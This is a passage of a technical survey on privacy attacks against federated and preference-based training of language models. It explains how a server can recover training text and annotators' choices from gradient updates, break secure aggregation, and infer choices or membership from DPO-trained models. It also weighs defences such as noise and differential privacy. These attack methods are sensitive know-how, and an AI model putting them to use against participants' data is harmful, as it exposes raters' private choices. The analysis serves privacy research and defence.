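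In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recover sentences exactly and subtract their gradients from the total, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. On Pythia-160M, a small model with a width of 768, they worked from the combined update of four participants with 128 sentences and 2,048 tokens. The first pass found 51 sentences, and repeated subtraction raised the number to 100. Recovery was complete for texts of up to 48 tokens but fell sharply at 96, which is shorter than many chatbot answers. Any noise they added reduced recovery to zero.

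Shrikanth and colleagues' comparison also gives reason for caution about DAGER's near-perfect scores. They could not recover a single complete sentence with it on Pythia or GPT-J, even below the token limit. The blocks in these two models are laid out differently inside from those in GPT-2 and Llama.

### What a reward model would send

The experiments differ in what the models were learning, and this matters for how far they carry over.

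| Work | Models | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | GPT-2, BERT, Llama | Mostly two-class classification, with one next-token test on GPT-2 |
| Feng and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | Classification into 2 or 10 classes |
| Li and Li | GPT-2, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B | Classification |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Next token |
| Kalikman and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma | Two-class classification with random labels |
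| Shrikanth and colleagues | Pythia, GPT-J | Next token |

None of these studies used a reward head. Classification is the closest substitute, because the classifiers also put a small layer on top of a language model and send the error back through all the blocks. Petrov and colleagues argue that their method works for any loss that depends in a nontrivial way on every input token. To check this, they replaced the usual classification loss with the overall size of the model's output, and ROUGE-1 stayed above 99. A reward model whose weights are all trained should therefore be vulnerable to the same attack, although this is an inference.

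The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues does not work on such a reward model because it needs the gradient of the output matrix, which a language model uses to score every possible next token. A reward model replaces that matrix with a head that outputs a single number. DPO keeps the matrix, but it raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so the two enter the gradient with opposite signs. The attack accepts a sentence only if its gradient appears in the total with a positive factor, so an attacker would have to relax that rule to use it on DPO.

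**Freezing the language model** changes the situation more than any of these details. If a phone trains only the reward head, it never sends a gradient for the blocks below. DAGER needs the gradients of the first two blocks, and TIGER used the first 15. What remains is one vector,

gradient of w = Σ cᵢ (h(Aᵢ) − h(Bᵢ))

with one entry for each dimension of the layer width. A span test on this vector is of little use. Even for one comparison it points along the difference between two representations, so neither representation need pass the test on its own. Each of them also summarises an entire prompt and response, which leaves no way to confirm the first token before looking for the second.

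This makes the known attacks inapplicable, but it doesn't prove that the text is safe. Specifying 900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 15,000 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold more than 65,000 bits. An attacker with a good enough search might still find the two texts that match the vector. Feng and colleagues suggest training only the added layers, and adding noise to their gradients, as a possible defence, but they did not test it. The defence would not protect an annotator's choice about a text the attacker already has, because the head's gradient is enough to reveal that choice.

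**Adapters** lie between these two cases. The common method, LoRA, freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The first has d rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. Its gradient is again a weighted sum of token vectors, so DAGER still works, but the limit falls from d to r tokens. With a rank of 256, Petrov and colleagues reached a ROUGE-1 of 94.8 on short film reviews. The comparison with 900 distinct tokens would far exceed that limit, and with a rank of 16 even a two-line question would exceed the limit. LoRA also starts with its second matrix at zero, which makes the first matrix's gradient zero at the first step, so Petrov and colleagues trained the model for three passes before attacking it. Kalikman and colleagues' main experiments include neither adapters nor dropout.

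### From the text to the choice

If the attack recovers the sequences in a batch, those from the same comparison will begin with the same prompt. In DAGER's search, they would appear as a branch, with one valid continuation at each step until the responses differ, and then two. TIGER would need to be changed because it penalises sequences that begin with the same token to avoid finding one sentence twice. Once the attacker has both responses, they can compute v and read the choice from the sign of its coefficient.

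The two steps might even happen at once. SOMP doesn't know the labels of its candidate texts, so it computes all their gradients with the same made-up label. Li and Li show that a classifier's label affects only the coefficients in the gradient, not the part that depends on the text, and report that a wrong label hardly affects which candidates the attack selects. The gradient of a preference loss, (σ(d) − z) · v, has the same structure, so an attacker could compute the gradient of every candidate comparison as if the annotator had chosen A. SOMP then fits a factor to each selected candidate, and that factor should be negative wherever the annotator chose B.

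None of these five papers attacks a reward model or a DPO update, and none recovers a text and then a preference. The closest is Feng and colleagues' attack, GRAB, which guesses the class labels together with the text. It recovered single sentences from BERT about as well without known labels as with them (88.6 against 87.7). Feng and colleagues write that GRAB can also recover the labels accurately, but their scores for these tests measure only the text.

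A high text-recovery score would not guarantee that an attack recovers the annotator's choice. If the two answers are copies of a program that differ in one line, an attack could recover 95% of the tokens and miss the only ones that distinguish the preferred answer. A few wrong words should matter less when two long answers differ throughout, because v should still point in roughly the right direction.

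## Recovering choices from the updates participants send

If a company sends the question about sleep to a thousand paid raters, its server lacks only their choices, and in theory it can read each one from the sign of a coefficient. This is harder in practice because phones usually take many training steps before they upload anything, and secure aggregation then replaces the separate uploads with their sum. Researchers have measured how much these two features hide, but only for other kinds of model. The closest experiments involve recommender systems and search engines, where the server also selects the items and only the person's reaction is private. None of these experiments involved an attack on a reward model or a DPO update, so applying their results to preference data requires some inference.

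### Clicks and votes on known items

Pham and colleagues call this arrangement interaction-based federated learning. The server sends a person films, search results or pictures, the person clicks or votes, and their device trains the model on these reactions and returns the new weights. The server knows which items it sent to whom. Cryptography could hide that as well, but they think it requires too much computation for wide use.

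The basic form of the RAIFLE attack needs only an honest-but-curious server. It works like gradient matching, except that the server guesses only the person's reactions, and tests each guess by training a copy of the model as the device would have done. A click is either 0 or 1, but the server lets its guesses take values in between so that it can adjust them gradually. The person probably clicked the items that end up with the highest values. For a user with 4,096 pictures, this search took about 20 seconds on one graphics processor.

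Pham and colleagues first tested RAIFLE on a federated recommender, using film records from 943 people (MovieLens-100K) and game records from 12,393 people (Steam-200K). Each device made 20 training passes over its data and did not share the vector describing its user's taste, so the attacker had to reconstruct that vector as well as the clicks. The researchers scored the attack with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that the person had chosen with the share of chosen items that the attack flagged. RAIFLE scored 0.983 for films and 0.923 for games, while an earlier attack that searched without gradients scored 0.593 and 0.671. A defence that penalises large changes to the item vectors cut RAIFLE's scores to 0.382 and 0.316.

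However, the recommender made the attack easy. It has a separate vector of weights for every film, and devices return the updated vectors, so the effect of each click appears in a different vector. A reward model has no weights reserved for a particular answer, so all comparisons change the same weights and the attacker has to separate their effects.

An experiment with pictures comes closer to that. Each device ran a fixed vision model and trained a small ranking model on its output, much as a phone might train a reward head on top of a frozen language model. Simulated users voted each picture up or down at random, and the devices made five passes through the data. Pham and colleagues measured success with AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random upvoted picture above a random downvoted one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

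With a vision model that outputs 512 features and a linear ranking model, the attack scored 1.000 for 512 pictures, 0.916 for 1,024 and 0.767 for 2,048. Recovery declined gradually once there were more votes than features. With another vision model, the score fell from 0.933 to 0.667 over the same range of votes-to-features ratios. Adding a layer of eight hidden units gave the attacker more weights to use and raised the score for 2,048 pictures from 0.767 to 0.924.

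Web search is the closest match to preference data in its loss function, because the ranking model learns from pairs of results in which the person clicked one and skipped the other. The devices took one training step per query, and each query had at most ten results. The table gives the AUC for a linear ranking model on simulated informational searches, with the original items and with items the server had altered.

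| Dataset | Queries | Original items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007 (46 features) | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MQ2007 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| MQ2007 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| MSLR-WEB10K (136 features) | 12 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 24 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 48 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

On MSLR-WEB10K, an honest-but-curious server did hardly better than guessing, even with 12 queries, when there were fewer results than features, so having enough weights is not sufficient. The attack worked when the features were replaced with random noise. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because each item then has unique features and a more visible effect on the gradient. The attack therefore probably failed on the original data because real search results are too similar, which is another form of the problem of nearly parallel vectors. Answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt may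 also be very similar, so a linear system that is solvable in theory may not be solvable in practice.

### When the search has a single answer

Pham and colleagues also prove when the search must find the best match. Let I be the list of m guesses, g(I) the weights that the simulated training returns, and θ the weights that the device uploaded. The attacker minimises the squared distance ‖θ − g(I)‖². If the second derivative of g with respect to the guesses is zero, this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point.

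The condition means that the returned weights change linearly with the guesses, g(I) = a + JI, where the vector a and matrix J are fixed. The squared distance is then quadratic in I, and its second derivative, 2JᵀJ, is never negative in any direction. If J also has rank m, which requires at least as many uploaded weights as items, the squared distance has exactly one lowest point. Pham and colleagues add that this single answer may still be wrong, because the device may not have trained the way the server assumes.

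A loss that penalises the squared error on each item separately meets the first condition, but pairwise losses usually do not. In Pham and colleagues' version for web search, the pair of results i and j gets the weight I_i(1 − I_j), which is 1 if the person clicked i and skipped j. This multiplies two guessed values, so the returned model weights are no longer a linear function of the guesses.

Preference comparisons also involve pairs, but they avoid this difficulty because the annotator must pick exactly one response. A single variable z therefore describes the outcome, and the gradient (σ(d) − z) · v changes linearly with z. The theorem then applies to an update made in one step, and its rank condition becomes the familiar requirement that the vectors v be linearly independent. With more steps, σ(d) depends on the choices the phone has already trained on, so the update no longer changes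 linearly with those choices.

### When the server alters the items

A malicious server can also change the items that devices train on, making them so distinctive that each reaction has its own recognisable effect on the weights. When the number of items was close to the number of features, this improved recovery of the reactions from little better than guessing to almost certain, as the last column of the table shows.

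The attack requires control over most of the features. With 48 queries from MSLR-WEB10K, the AUC was 0.51 when half the features were altered, 0.65 when three quarters were, and 0.80 when all were. The attack also degrades the training data. When 20 to 40% of users received random features, the quality of the resulting search ranking fell by about 5 to 10%, although the server could limit the damage by attacking fewer users or discarding the updates of those it attacks.

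With pictures, the server could not set the features directly, so it changed the pixels slightly to steer the features the vision model extracted. This helped only a little, and when one of the vision models was paired with a linear ranking model, it made the results slightly worse (0.919 instead of 0.933).

Pham and colleagues say that their method does not yet extend to natural text. A rater reads both answers and would notice if they were noise, but the server could still choose which genuine pairs to send. If it sent a rater forty pairs on unrelated subjects, with answers that differed sharply, the vectors would probably be easier to separate than those for forty near-identical summaries. A project might well choose such a varied set for good reasons, and a check on the rater's phone would not detect anything wrong with it.

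### Counting labels in classifiers

A larger body of work recovers the labels on which a classifier was trained. Here the server usually does not have the inputs, and the attack relies on the final layer, which has a separate set of weights and a constant, the bias, for each class. For a batch of B examples trained in one step, the gradient of the bias for class j is

gradient of b_j = (P_j − N_j) / B

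where N_j is the number of examples labelled j and P_j is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigns to class j over the batch. If an untrained model gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each on four pictures, P for "cat" is 2. A gradient of −0.25 then means that N is 2 + 4 × 0.25, so three of the four pictures were cats.

The attacker can read the gradient but has to estimate P_j without seeing the pictures. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) trace how researchers dealt with this in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*. *iDLG* avoided the problem by handling only one example, where the gradient's sign reveals the label. The first method for batches worked only if no class appeared twice. Later methods could count repeated labels, but several needed particular activation functions, and one worked well only on untrained models.

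Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, removed most of these restrictions. Their server runs the model on a small set of its own labelled images to measure how much probability the model typically gives to wrong classes, then estimates the label counts by least squares. These probabilities change during training if the device takes several local steps, so the server simulates how training on the estimated counts would have changed the model's outputs and compares the result with the model it received. It corrects the estimate if the two differ, and five corrections were usually enough.

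On untrained models, across eight combinations of dataset and network, this recovered at least 99.6% of the labels after one local step and between 90.4% and 100% after ten. Recovery declined as training progressed, to about 80% by the time the model reached 80% accuracy. Chen and Vikalo explain that an accurate model's updates are small, so noise and estimation errors affect recovery more.

As it stands, this method cannot work on a reward model, because a reward head has no separate weights for each class and the gradient for its constant term is always zero. Even if the server could obtain a count, such as 12 choices of the left answer in 20 comparisons, it would learn nothing about the annotator's views if the order was random. To connect a sign in the gradient with a particular answer, the attacker needs the preference axis v, and therefore the text.

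An attacker who has the text can compute the model's probability for each comparison exactly, whereas Chen and Vikalo's server estimates it from similar data. The two possible coefficients also stay exactly 1 apart however accurate the model becomes. The reasons Chen and Vikalo give for recovery getting harder during training should therefore not apply when the comparisons are known, although v may get shorter or longer.

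### How much several local steps hide

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK* that attacks on gradients do much worse under the conditions of real federated learning. They reconstructed four small pictures at a time and scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, treating anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. One of their two attacks scored 0.019 after a single local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They also prove, for a simple network, why the error grows. The server divides the total change in the weights by the step size and treats the result as one gradient, but the total also includes the gradients from all the later steps.

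Knowing more about the device's training hardly helped the server. After ten small batches, the score was 0.143 if the server knew the batch size and other settings and 0.145 if it did not. However, Song, Wang and Zuazua (2023), in *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, report substantially better image reconstructions after several local steps than earlier attacks produced. They estimate the model's intermediate states by interpolating between its start and end points.

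Local training hinders the recovery of labels much less than the recovery of pictures. Chen and Vikalo lost at most a tenth of the labels after ten steps on untrained models, and Pham and colleagues recovered nearly all the film choices after 20 passes. This makes sense because four colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels contain 12,288 unknown numbers, while four choices contain four bits.

Plain gradient descent hides even less when it trains a reward head on a frozen language model. The vectors v never change, so each time the phone processes a given comparison, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the total. The coefficient varies in size but always has the same sign, so that comparison's contributions cannot cancel each other.

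Take the earlier reward head with three weights, the same three comparisons and the choices A, B and A. This time the phone trains on one comparison at a time, with a step size of 1, and goes through the data twice. The coefficients are:

| Comparison | Choice | First pass | Second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.50 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| 2 | B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 3 | A | −0.44 | −0.29 | −0.73 |

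The weights start at zero and end at (1.26, 0.22, 1.57). Since training moves against the gradient, the server reverses the signs and solves the same equations as before:

c₁ + c₃ = −1.26, c₂ + c₃ = −0.22, 2c₁ − c₂ = −1.57

The solution is the column of totals, and its signs give the choices A, B, A. The server did not have to know how many passes the phone made or in what order. The step size affects only the scale of the totals, not their signs.

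The local steps have some effect because the two possible values of each coefficient are no longer known in advance. The server therefore cannot place its threshold halfway between them to guard against noise unless it simulates the training. The first comparison added only −0.03 in the second pass, because by then the model strongly favoured the answer the annotator had chosen. The result also depends on training with plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the total is no longer a combination of the vectors v. The devices in the film experiment used Adam, so Pham and colleagues simulated the whole process.

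If the phone also trains the language model, as in DPO, the vectors shift, though less if the steps are small. An attacker could again simulate the training and search for the choices that reproduce the update, but the convexity theorem would no longer rule out a wrong answer.

### What else protects real systems

Zhu and colleagues tested nine published attacks on federated training with 10 or 100 participants, who each made at least one full pass through their pictures in batches of 10 or 50. In one test, each participant had around 400 training pictures and took about 40 steps per round. The original gradient-matching attack, which had produced good copies from a single gradient, produced images in which it was hard to make out anything. *iDLG* did even worse because it infers one label from an update that reflects hundreds of pictures, and the wrong label then misdirects the search for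 the picture.

Zhu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that none of the attacks can effectively breach private data in realistic settings. But in their own results, an attack called Robbing the Fed recovered good pictures even after several local steps. It requires the server to insert two extra layers at the front of the model, which noticeably harmed training. Their conclusion therefore holds better for servers that follow the protocol than for those that do not.

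Du and colleagues find two further obstacles: the stage of training and the ordinary processing that many systems apply to updates before sending them. When they trained the image network VGG-11 for 100 rounds, the attacks stopped producing recognisable pictures after about 15. Rounding every number in the gradient to two bits, which saves bandwidth, defeated the attacks on one network and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Limiting the gradient's length had almost no effect on the attacks.

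These findings are mainly about recovering private inputs, such as a prompt someone types into a model on their phone. They do not show that labels are safe. Du and colleagues note that most of the attacks they study assume the attacker already has the labels or can reliably infer them beforehand, and their experiments measure only the quality of the pictures.

Coarse rounding removes the fine detail that image reconstruction depends on, but an upload that kept only the sign of each number would still be enough to recover the choice in one known comparison, because its signs would either match those of v or all be opposite. Rounding is more of an obstacle in a batch, where it can erase the small differences between overlapping comparisons. Limiting the gradient's length does not change its direction or signs.

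In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Wang and Li inspected implementations of earlier attacks on language models and found that all of them computed the participant's gradient with the model in evaluation mode, which switches dropout off. A real participant would use training mode. When Wang and Li corrected this for LAMP, which they considered the strongest attack on text at the time, it recovered far less. The attack was also weaker on larger models, and even under the best conditions it could reconstruct only a short sentence in the right order. They conclude that such attacks pose a minimal threat to large language models under standard federated learning.

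DAGER and the attack by Feng and colleagues have since weakened this conclusion for text, but the point about dropout also matters for choices. With dropout on, the server's version of v is only approximate. How much this matters depends on the model. Suppose a representation has 4,096 entries of similar size and dropout removes a tenth of them, independently for each answer. The random error along v is then typically about 0.7% of the representation's length, so the sign for a single comparison remains readable unless the two representations differ by less than about 2%. The errors would do more damage with many overlapping comparisons in one update.

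A more basic limitation is that all the attacks described here ran against simulated participants, and in the search experiments the clicks were simulated too. Pham and colleagues noted in slides for a 2025 security conference that federated recommenders had attracted research but no real-world deployment. The results may not carry over to real annotators, who drop out, use different software versions and contribute uneven amounts of data. A server that simulates their training may get these details wrong.

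### What a sum hides

Secure aggregation blocks attacks that read one person's update, which makes it the strongest protection built into the protocol. But a sum of updates is also a sum over comparisons, so it has the same form as a large batch from one phone. If the server assigned the comparisons, it also knows every vector v and which person judged each pair.

When 50 raters each judge 40 different pairs to train a reward head with 4,096 weights on a frozen language model, the server has 4,096 equations and 2,000 unknown coefficients. If the vectors are linearly independent and the upload is precise enough, the server can solve for every coefficient, read each choice from its sign, and look up which rater judged that pair. With 1,000 raters there are 40,000 unknowns, and the equations no longer have a unique solution. Training the whole language model would add many more equations, but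 the vectors would also change differently on each phone over several local steps.

This is an inference from the algebra, and the real vectors may overlap too much for it to work at this scale. As a simple precaution, the company could give the same 40 pairs to all 50 raters in a round. The sum would then reveal only how many raters chose each answer, unless they were unanimous, in which case it would reveal everyone's choice.

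*Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a related leak on image classifiers. The server does not have the participants' pictures, so it cannot compute the vectors that enter the final layer. Instead, it sends each participant a slightly different copy of the model, in which one layer produces the same output for any input. The final layer then receives the same vector, set by the server, for every picture that a participant has.

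For each class, the gradient of the final layer's weights is now the sum of the participants' bias gradients, each multiplied by a known vector. This gives m equations, one for each input to the final layer. The sum of the bias gradients gives one more, in which every participant has a coefficient of 1. The server solves these equations for the separate bias gradients and converts each one into label counts. The solution is unique if the participants' vectors, with the coefficient 1 appended to each, are linearly independent, which is possible for at most m + 1 participants per round, or 513 when m = 512.

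In tests with five participants and 1,024 pictures each, Wang and colleagues recovered every label count on all five datasets. Two older methods, applied directly to the sum, recovered 0 to 9% and 2 to 99% of the combined counts, and could not tell which participant they came from. A participant might not notice the server's changes, because in the networks examined for stealth the server had changed only 128 parameters and the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as normal ones.

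Making the representations of all inputs identical, as their trick does, would fail on a reward head. The difference h(A) − h(B) would be zero for every pair, so the gradient would be zero whichever response the annotator chose. A server that wrote the comparisons doesn't need the trick, because it can compute the vectors from the texts. It wouldn't have to alter the model, so participants would have no tampering to detect. This attack is inferred, and it would need only a curious server with good records, whereas the measured attack required a malicious one.

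A malicious server can also isolate one participant's update. Pham and colleagues gave one user ordinary or altered items and gave everyone else items whose features were all zero, which produce no update. The sum was then just the target's update, and the AUC was 1.00 whether there were 10 or 1,000 participants. In preference training, the server could send everyone else pairs of identical answers, which also produce a zero gradient. Raters would probably find this odd, and their phones could check for it.

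Noise did stop the attack. Pham and colleagues had each user add random noise to the update under local DP, first without secure aggregation. The table shows the attack's results on the search data with altered items, next to ranking quality from a separate simulation. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top.

| Privacy budget ε | Attack AUC | Ranking quality |
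|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.80 | 0.315 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.301 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.228 |

An ε of 100 provides almost no privacy guarantee, yet it brought this attack's performance most of the way down to chance. The drop may be due as much to the attack being weak as to the protection. On the games data, where every item had its own weights, the AUC was still 0.72 at ε = 100 and 0.90 at ε = 500.

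Secure aggregation makes the same noise more protective because every participant's noise ends up in the sum. The server could reduce everyone else's update to zero, but it could not remove the noise they had added. In a test with four queries per user and ε = 500, the AUC for the targeted user was 0.75 with 10 participants, 0.60 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000. This protection depends on the other participants being real, because if the server fills the round with fake ones that add no noise, only the target's own noise remains.

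## What the finished model still reveals about its training choices

Someone who downloads a finished chatbot gets only the final weights, not the update a phone sent after its owner answered the question about sleep. In those weights, that choice is mixed with perhaps a hundred thousand others. Researchers have tested whether such models reveal which response the annotator preferred, and whether the comparison was in the training data at all.

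### Guessing choices from the model's scores

Jiang and colleagues give their attacker the prompt, both responses and a model trained with DPO. The attacker scores each response by

log π_θ(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)

and guesses that the annotator preferred the one with the higher score. Here π_θ is the trained model and π_base is the pretrained model it grew out of. This is the DPO score without β and with an earlier reference model, and training raises it for the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

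Many of these guesses would be right even if the comparison had never been in the training data, so a high success rate is not evidence of a leak. A model that has learned from other people's choices to avoid recommending sedatives will favour the sleep-hygiene answer, as most annotators did. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* describes the same effect in image classifiers. Even with label DP at ε = 0.1, an attacker could infer training labels from the model's predictions.

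Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, deal with this by comparing the attacker with one who knows only the inputs and how inputs and labels usually go together. Jiang and colleagues make a similar correction, which they call the memorization advantage:

MemAdv = [A(π_θ, train) − A(π_prior, train)] − [A(π_θ, test) − A(π_prior, test)]

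A is the share of choices the attacker guesses correctly, on either training or held-out comparisons. The prior model, π_prior, is the pretrained model before any training on the choices. With that model, the attacker picks the response to which the model assigns the higher probability. Suppose the attacker guesses 76% of the training choices correctly with the trained model and 52% with the prior model. For the held-out choices, the figures are 65% and 51%, respectively. Training then adds 24 percentage points on the training comparisons and 14 on the held-out ones, so the memorization advantage is 10 points.

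The table gives the measured values in percentage points. The first four methods randomise how each choice affects training, and each has a result for ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO | 0.01 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 1.02 |
| Randomised response | 0.17 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 1.21 |
| Duchi | 0.21 / 0.85 | 0.18 / 0.54 | 0.14 / 0.62 |
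| Piecewise | 0.15 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.06 / 0.53 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |

The gap between ordinary DPO and the protected runs is large and appears on all three datasets. The ranking of the protected runs means little, because Jiang and colleagues mostly trained with one random seed, and reward accuracy in their preliminary runs varied by about a point between seeds.

DPO itself may not account for the whole gap. The ordinary DPO runs began with the usual fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, while the protected runs began with fine-tuning on both responses equally. The attacker compares the final model with the pretrained one, so the score reflects anything the model memorised in either stage. Running ordinary DPO after fine-tuning on both responses equally would show how much each stage contributes, but the paper does not report such a run.

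### What an average says about one person

An advantage of 9.76 points means the attacker guesses about ten more choices correctly per hundred training comparisons than generalisation and the prior would explain. The attacker still gets many wrong, and cannot tell from a guess alone whether it is wrong.

The extra correct guesses probably aren't spread evenly across people. If most people prefer the sleep-hygiene answer, an attacker will guess that choice correctly without memorisation. Memorisation matters for the person who chose the sedative, because the general pattern would lead the attacker to guess wrong. In the example above, the attacker gets 35 of every hundred held-out choices wrong. If training turned ten of those errors into correct guesses and changed no others, it would expose more than a quarter of the choices that went against the pattern. These choices also reveal the most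 about a person. The uneven spread is an inference, since Jiang and colleagues report only averages and do not separate common choices from unusual ones.

The test also doesn't account for how far apart the two scores are. An attacker who guessed only when the gap was wide might be right far more often, but would make guesses about fewer people.

The near-zero scores also don't verify the privacy guarantee. If an attacker starts at even odds and guesses a choice correctly with probability a, then e^ε must be at least a / (1 − a). A success rate of 60% therefore shows only that ε is at least 0.4. Ordinary DPO offers no guarantee at any ε, yet a gain of 9.76 points from even odds would be compatible with ε = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues call the attack a sanity check that gives a lower bound on leakage, and the guarantee for the other runs depends on their proof.

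### Was this comparison in the training data?

Membership inference asks a different question, and Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack for it called PREMIA. (They are not the team behind GRAB.) For a single response, PREMIA compares its probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model:

ρ(y) = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A high ratio for a chosen response, or a low one for a rejected response, suggests that the model trained on it. For a whole comparison, the attack takes the difference

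Δρ = ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected)

and predicts that the comparison was in the training data if Δρ exceeds a threshold. The reference is either the pretrained model or a version fine-tuned before preference training. An attacker could have this for an open model, but often not for a commercial one.

The attack was tested on models trained with DPO and on models trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method. PPO training starts by training a reward model on the comparisons. The language model then writes its own responses to the prompts and learns to write ones the reward model scores highly, so the comparisons affect it only through those scores.

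Feng and colleagues used two datasets. The first contains questions and answers from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more votes. The second contains film reviews from IMDB, where the preferred text is the one with positive sentiment. The table shows the AUC for whole comparisons, which is the chance that a random training comparison scores higher than a random held-out one.

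| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, all the DPO models leaked heavily, while the PPO models leaked little. The attack worked better when it used both responses. For Mistral trained with DPO, the AUC was 0.803 using only the chosen response and 0.760 using only the rejected one. The attack also worked without an exact reference model. When the 3B and 7B versions of OpenLLaMA served as references for each other, the AUCs were 0.863 and 0.882.

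The film reviews were an easier task, and the larger models leaked little on them even with DPO. Feng and colleagues explain that a capable model learns the general rule so quickly that it has less need to memorise examples. Model size alone doesn't predict the risk, because among the four GPT-2 models, the larger ones were less vulnerable on film reviews but slightly more vulnerable on Stack Exchange.

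### Why DPO leaked more than PPO

DPO directly changes the probabilities of the texts in the training data, which are what PREMIA measures. PPO trains the language model on responses it generates itself, so even if the reward model has memorised a comparison, that changes the probabilities of the original responses only indirectly.

Feng and colleagues also argue theoretically that DPO overfits the preference data more than PPO, which makes membership easier to infer. The argument depends on strong simplifications, such as dropping the term that keeps the trained model close to its reference and assuming that the models it compares optimise their objectives perfectly. It gives a reason to expect the measured gap but does not prove that every DPO model leaks more.

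*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) reports that Google's Gemma models with two and seven billion weights memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the examples in one dataset when trained with IPO, a close relative of DPO. When the examples were used only to train a reward model, the final language model memorised 0.9% of them. On a second dataset the rates were 0.6% and 0%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the data. These figures measure memorisation of the code, not of anyone's choice between two versions of it.

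*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on maths problems. Training directly on worked solutions left a much stronger trace of which problems were in the training set than reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer. Reinforcement learning left a weak trace even though it raised accuracy from 54.9% to 71.8% and 59 of the 64 training problems contributed to an update. The reward never used the reference solutions, so the model was not directly rewarded for making them more probable.

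PPO's lower leakage didn't come with worse performance in the main comparison either. Mistral's average reward on Stack Exchange was −0.77 with PPO and −1.04 with DPO, where higher is better. But PREMIA attacked only the language models, so the PPO results are not evidence that the reward model is safe. A reward model trains directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, and in the federated setting the phones may train it and receive it back from the server.

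### Knowing that a comparison was used, and knowing the choice

PREMIA requires knowing which response the annotator chose, because its formula for Δρ subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's. An AUC of 0.93 therefore measures how well the attack detects that a comparison was used in training, and does not directly measure how often an attacker could work out an unknown choice.

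The two attacks are still similar. If an attacker puts the responses in a fixed order and computes ρ(A) − ρ(B), the sign is the same as in Jiang and colleagues' test with the same reference model, because taking logarithms doesn't change which ratio is larger. The attacker can use the sign to guess which response the annotator chose. An attacker who doesn't know the choice could use only the absolute size of the difference to infer membership, which would probably work less well than the published attack.

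Mistral's results on film reviews show that it can be easy to infer which response was preferred but hard to infer whether the comparison was used in training. After a fifth of a pass through the data, the DPO model distinguished preferred from rejected reviews over 90% of the time, but PREMIA could barely identify which comparisons had been in training. The preferred review was always the positive one, so a reader could also have picked it without a model. The reverse happens when a company assigns a comparison to a paid rater, because the company knows the comparison was used but not which response the rater chose.

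### Leaks through the best of several answers

Both attacks need the probability a model assigns to a given text, which many chatbot services don't provide. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a method that needs only the service's answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N candidate answers, a reward model scores them, and the service returns the highest-scoring one.

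An attacker who wants to know whether the sleep comparison trained the reward model would write prompts that tend to produce answers like the two in the comparison. The attacker could send these prompts many times and estimate how often the service returns each kind of answer. If training on the annotator's choice had raised the sedative answer's score a little, the service would return that kind slightly more often. A small change in scores can have a larger effect if the service always returns the highest-scoring candidate. If two candidates score 1.00 and 1.05, the service always returns the second, but if one person's data moves the scores to 1.06 and 1.04, it always returns the first.

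Jain and colleagues do not carry out this attack. They bound the leakage of a modified procedure, PrivBoN, which adds random noise to every score before choosing. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale

s = 2Δ_r / ε

where Δ_r is the most that one person's data can change any score. They prove that each selection is then ε-differentially private. With Δ_r = 0.1 and ε = 1, s is 0.2. In the example, the second candidate would win 56% of the time with the original scores and 48% with the changed ones, so a single answer would reveal little.

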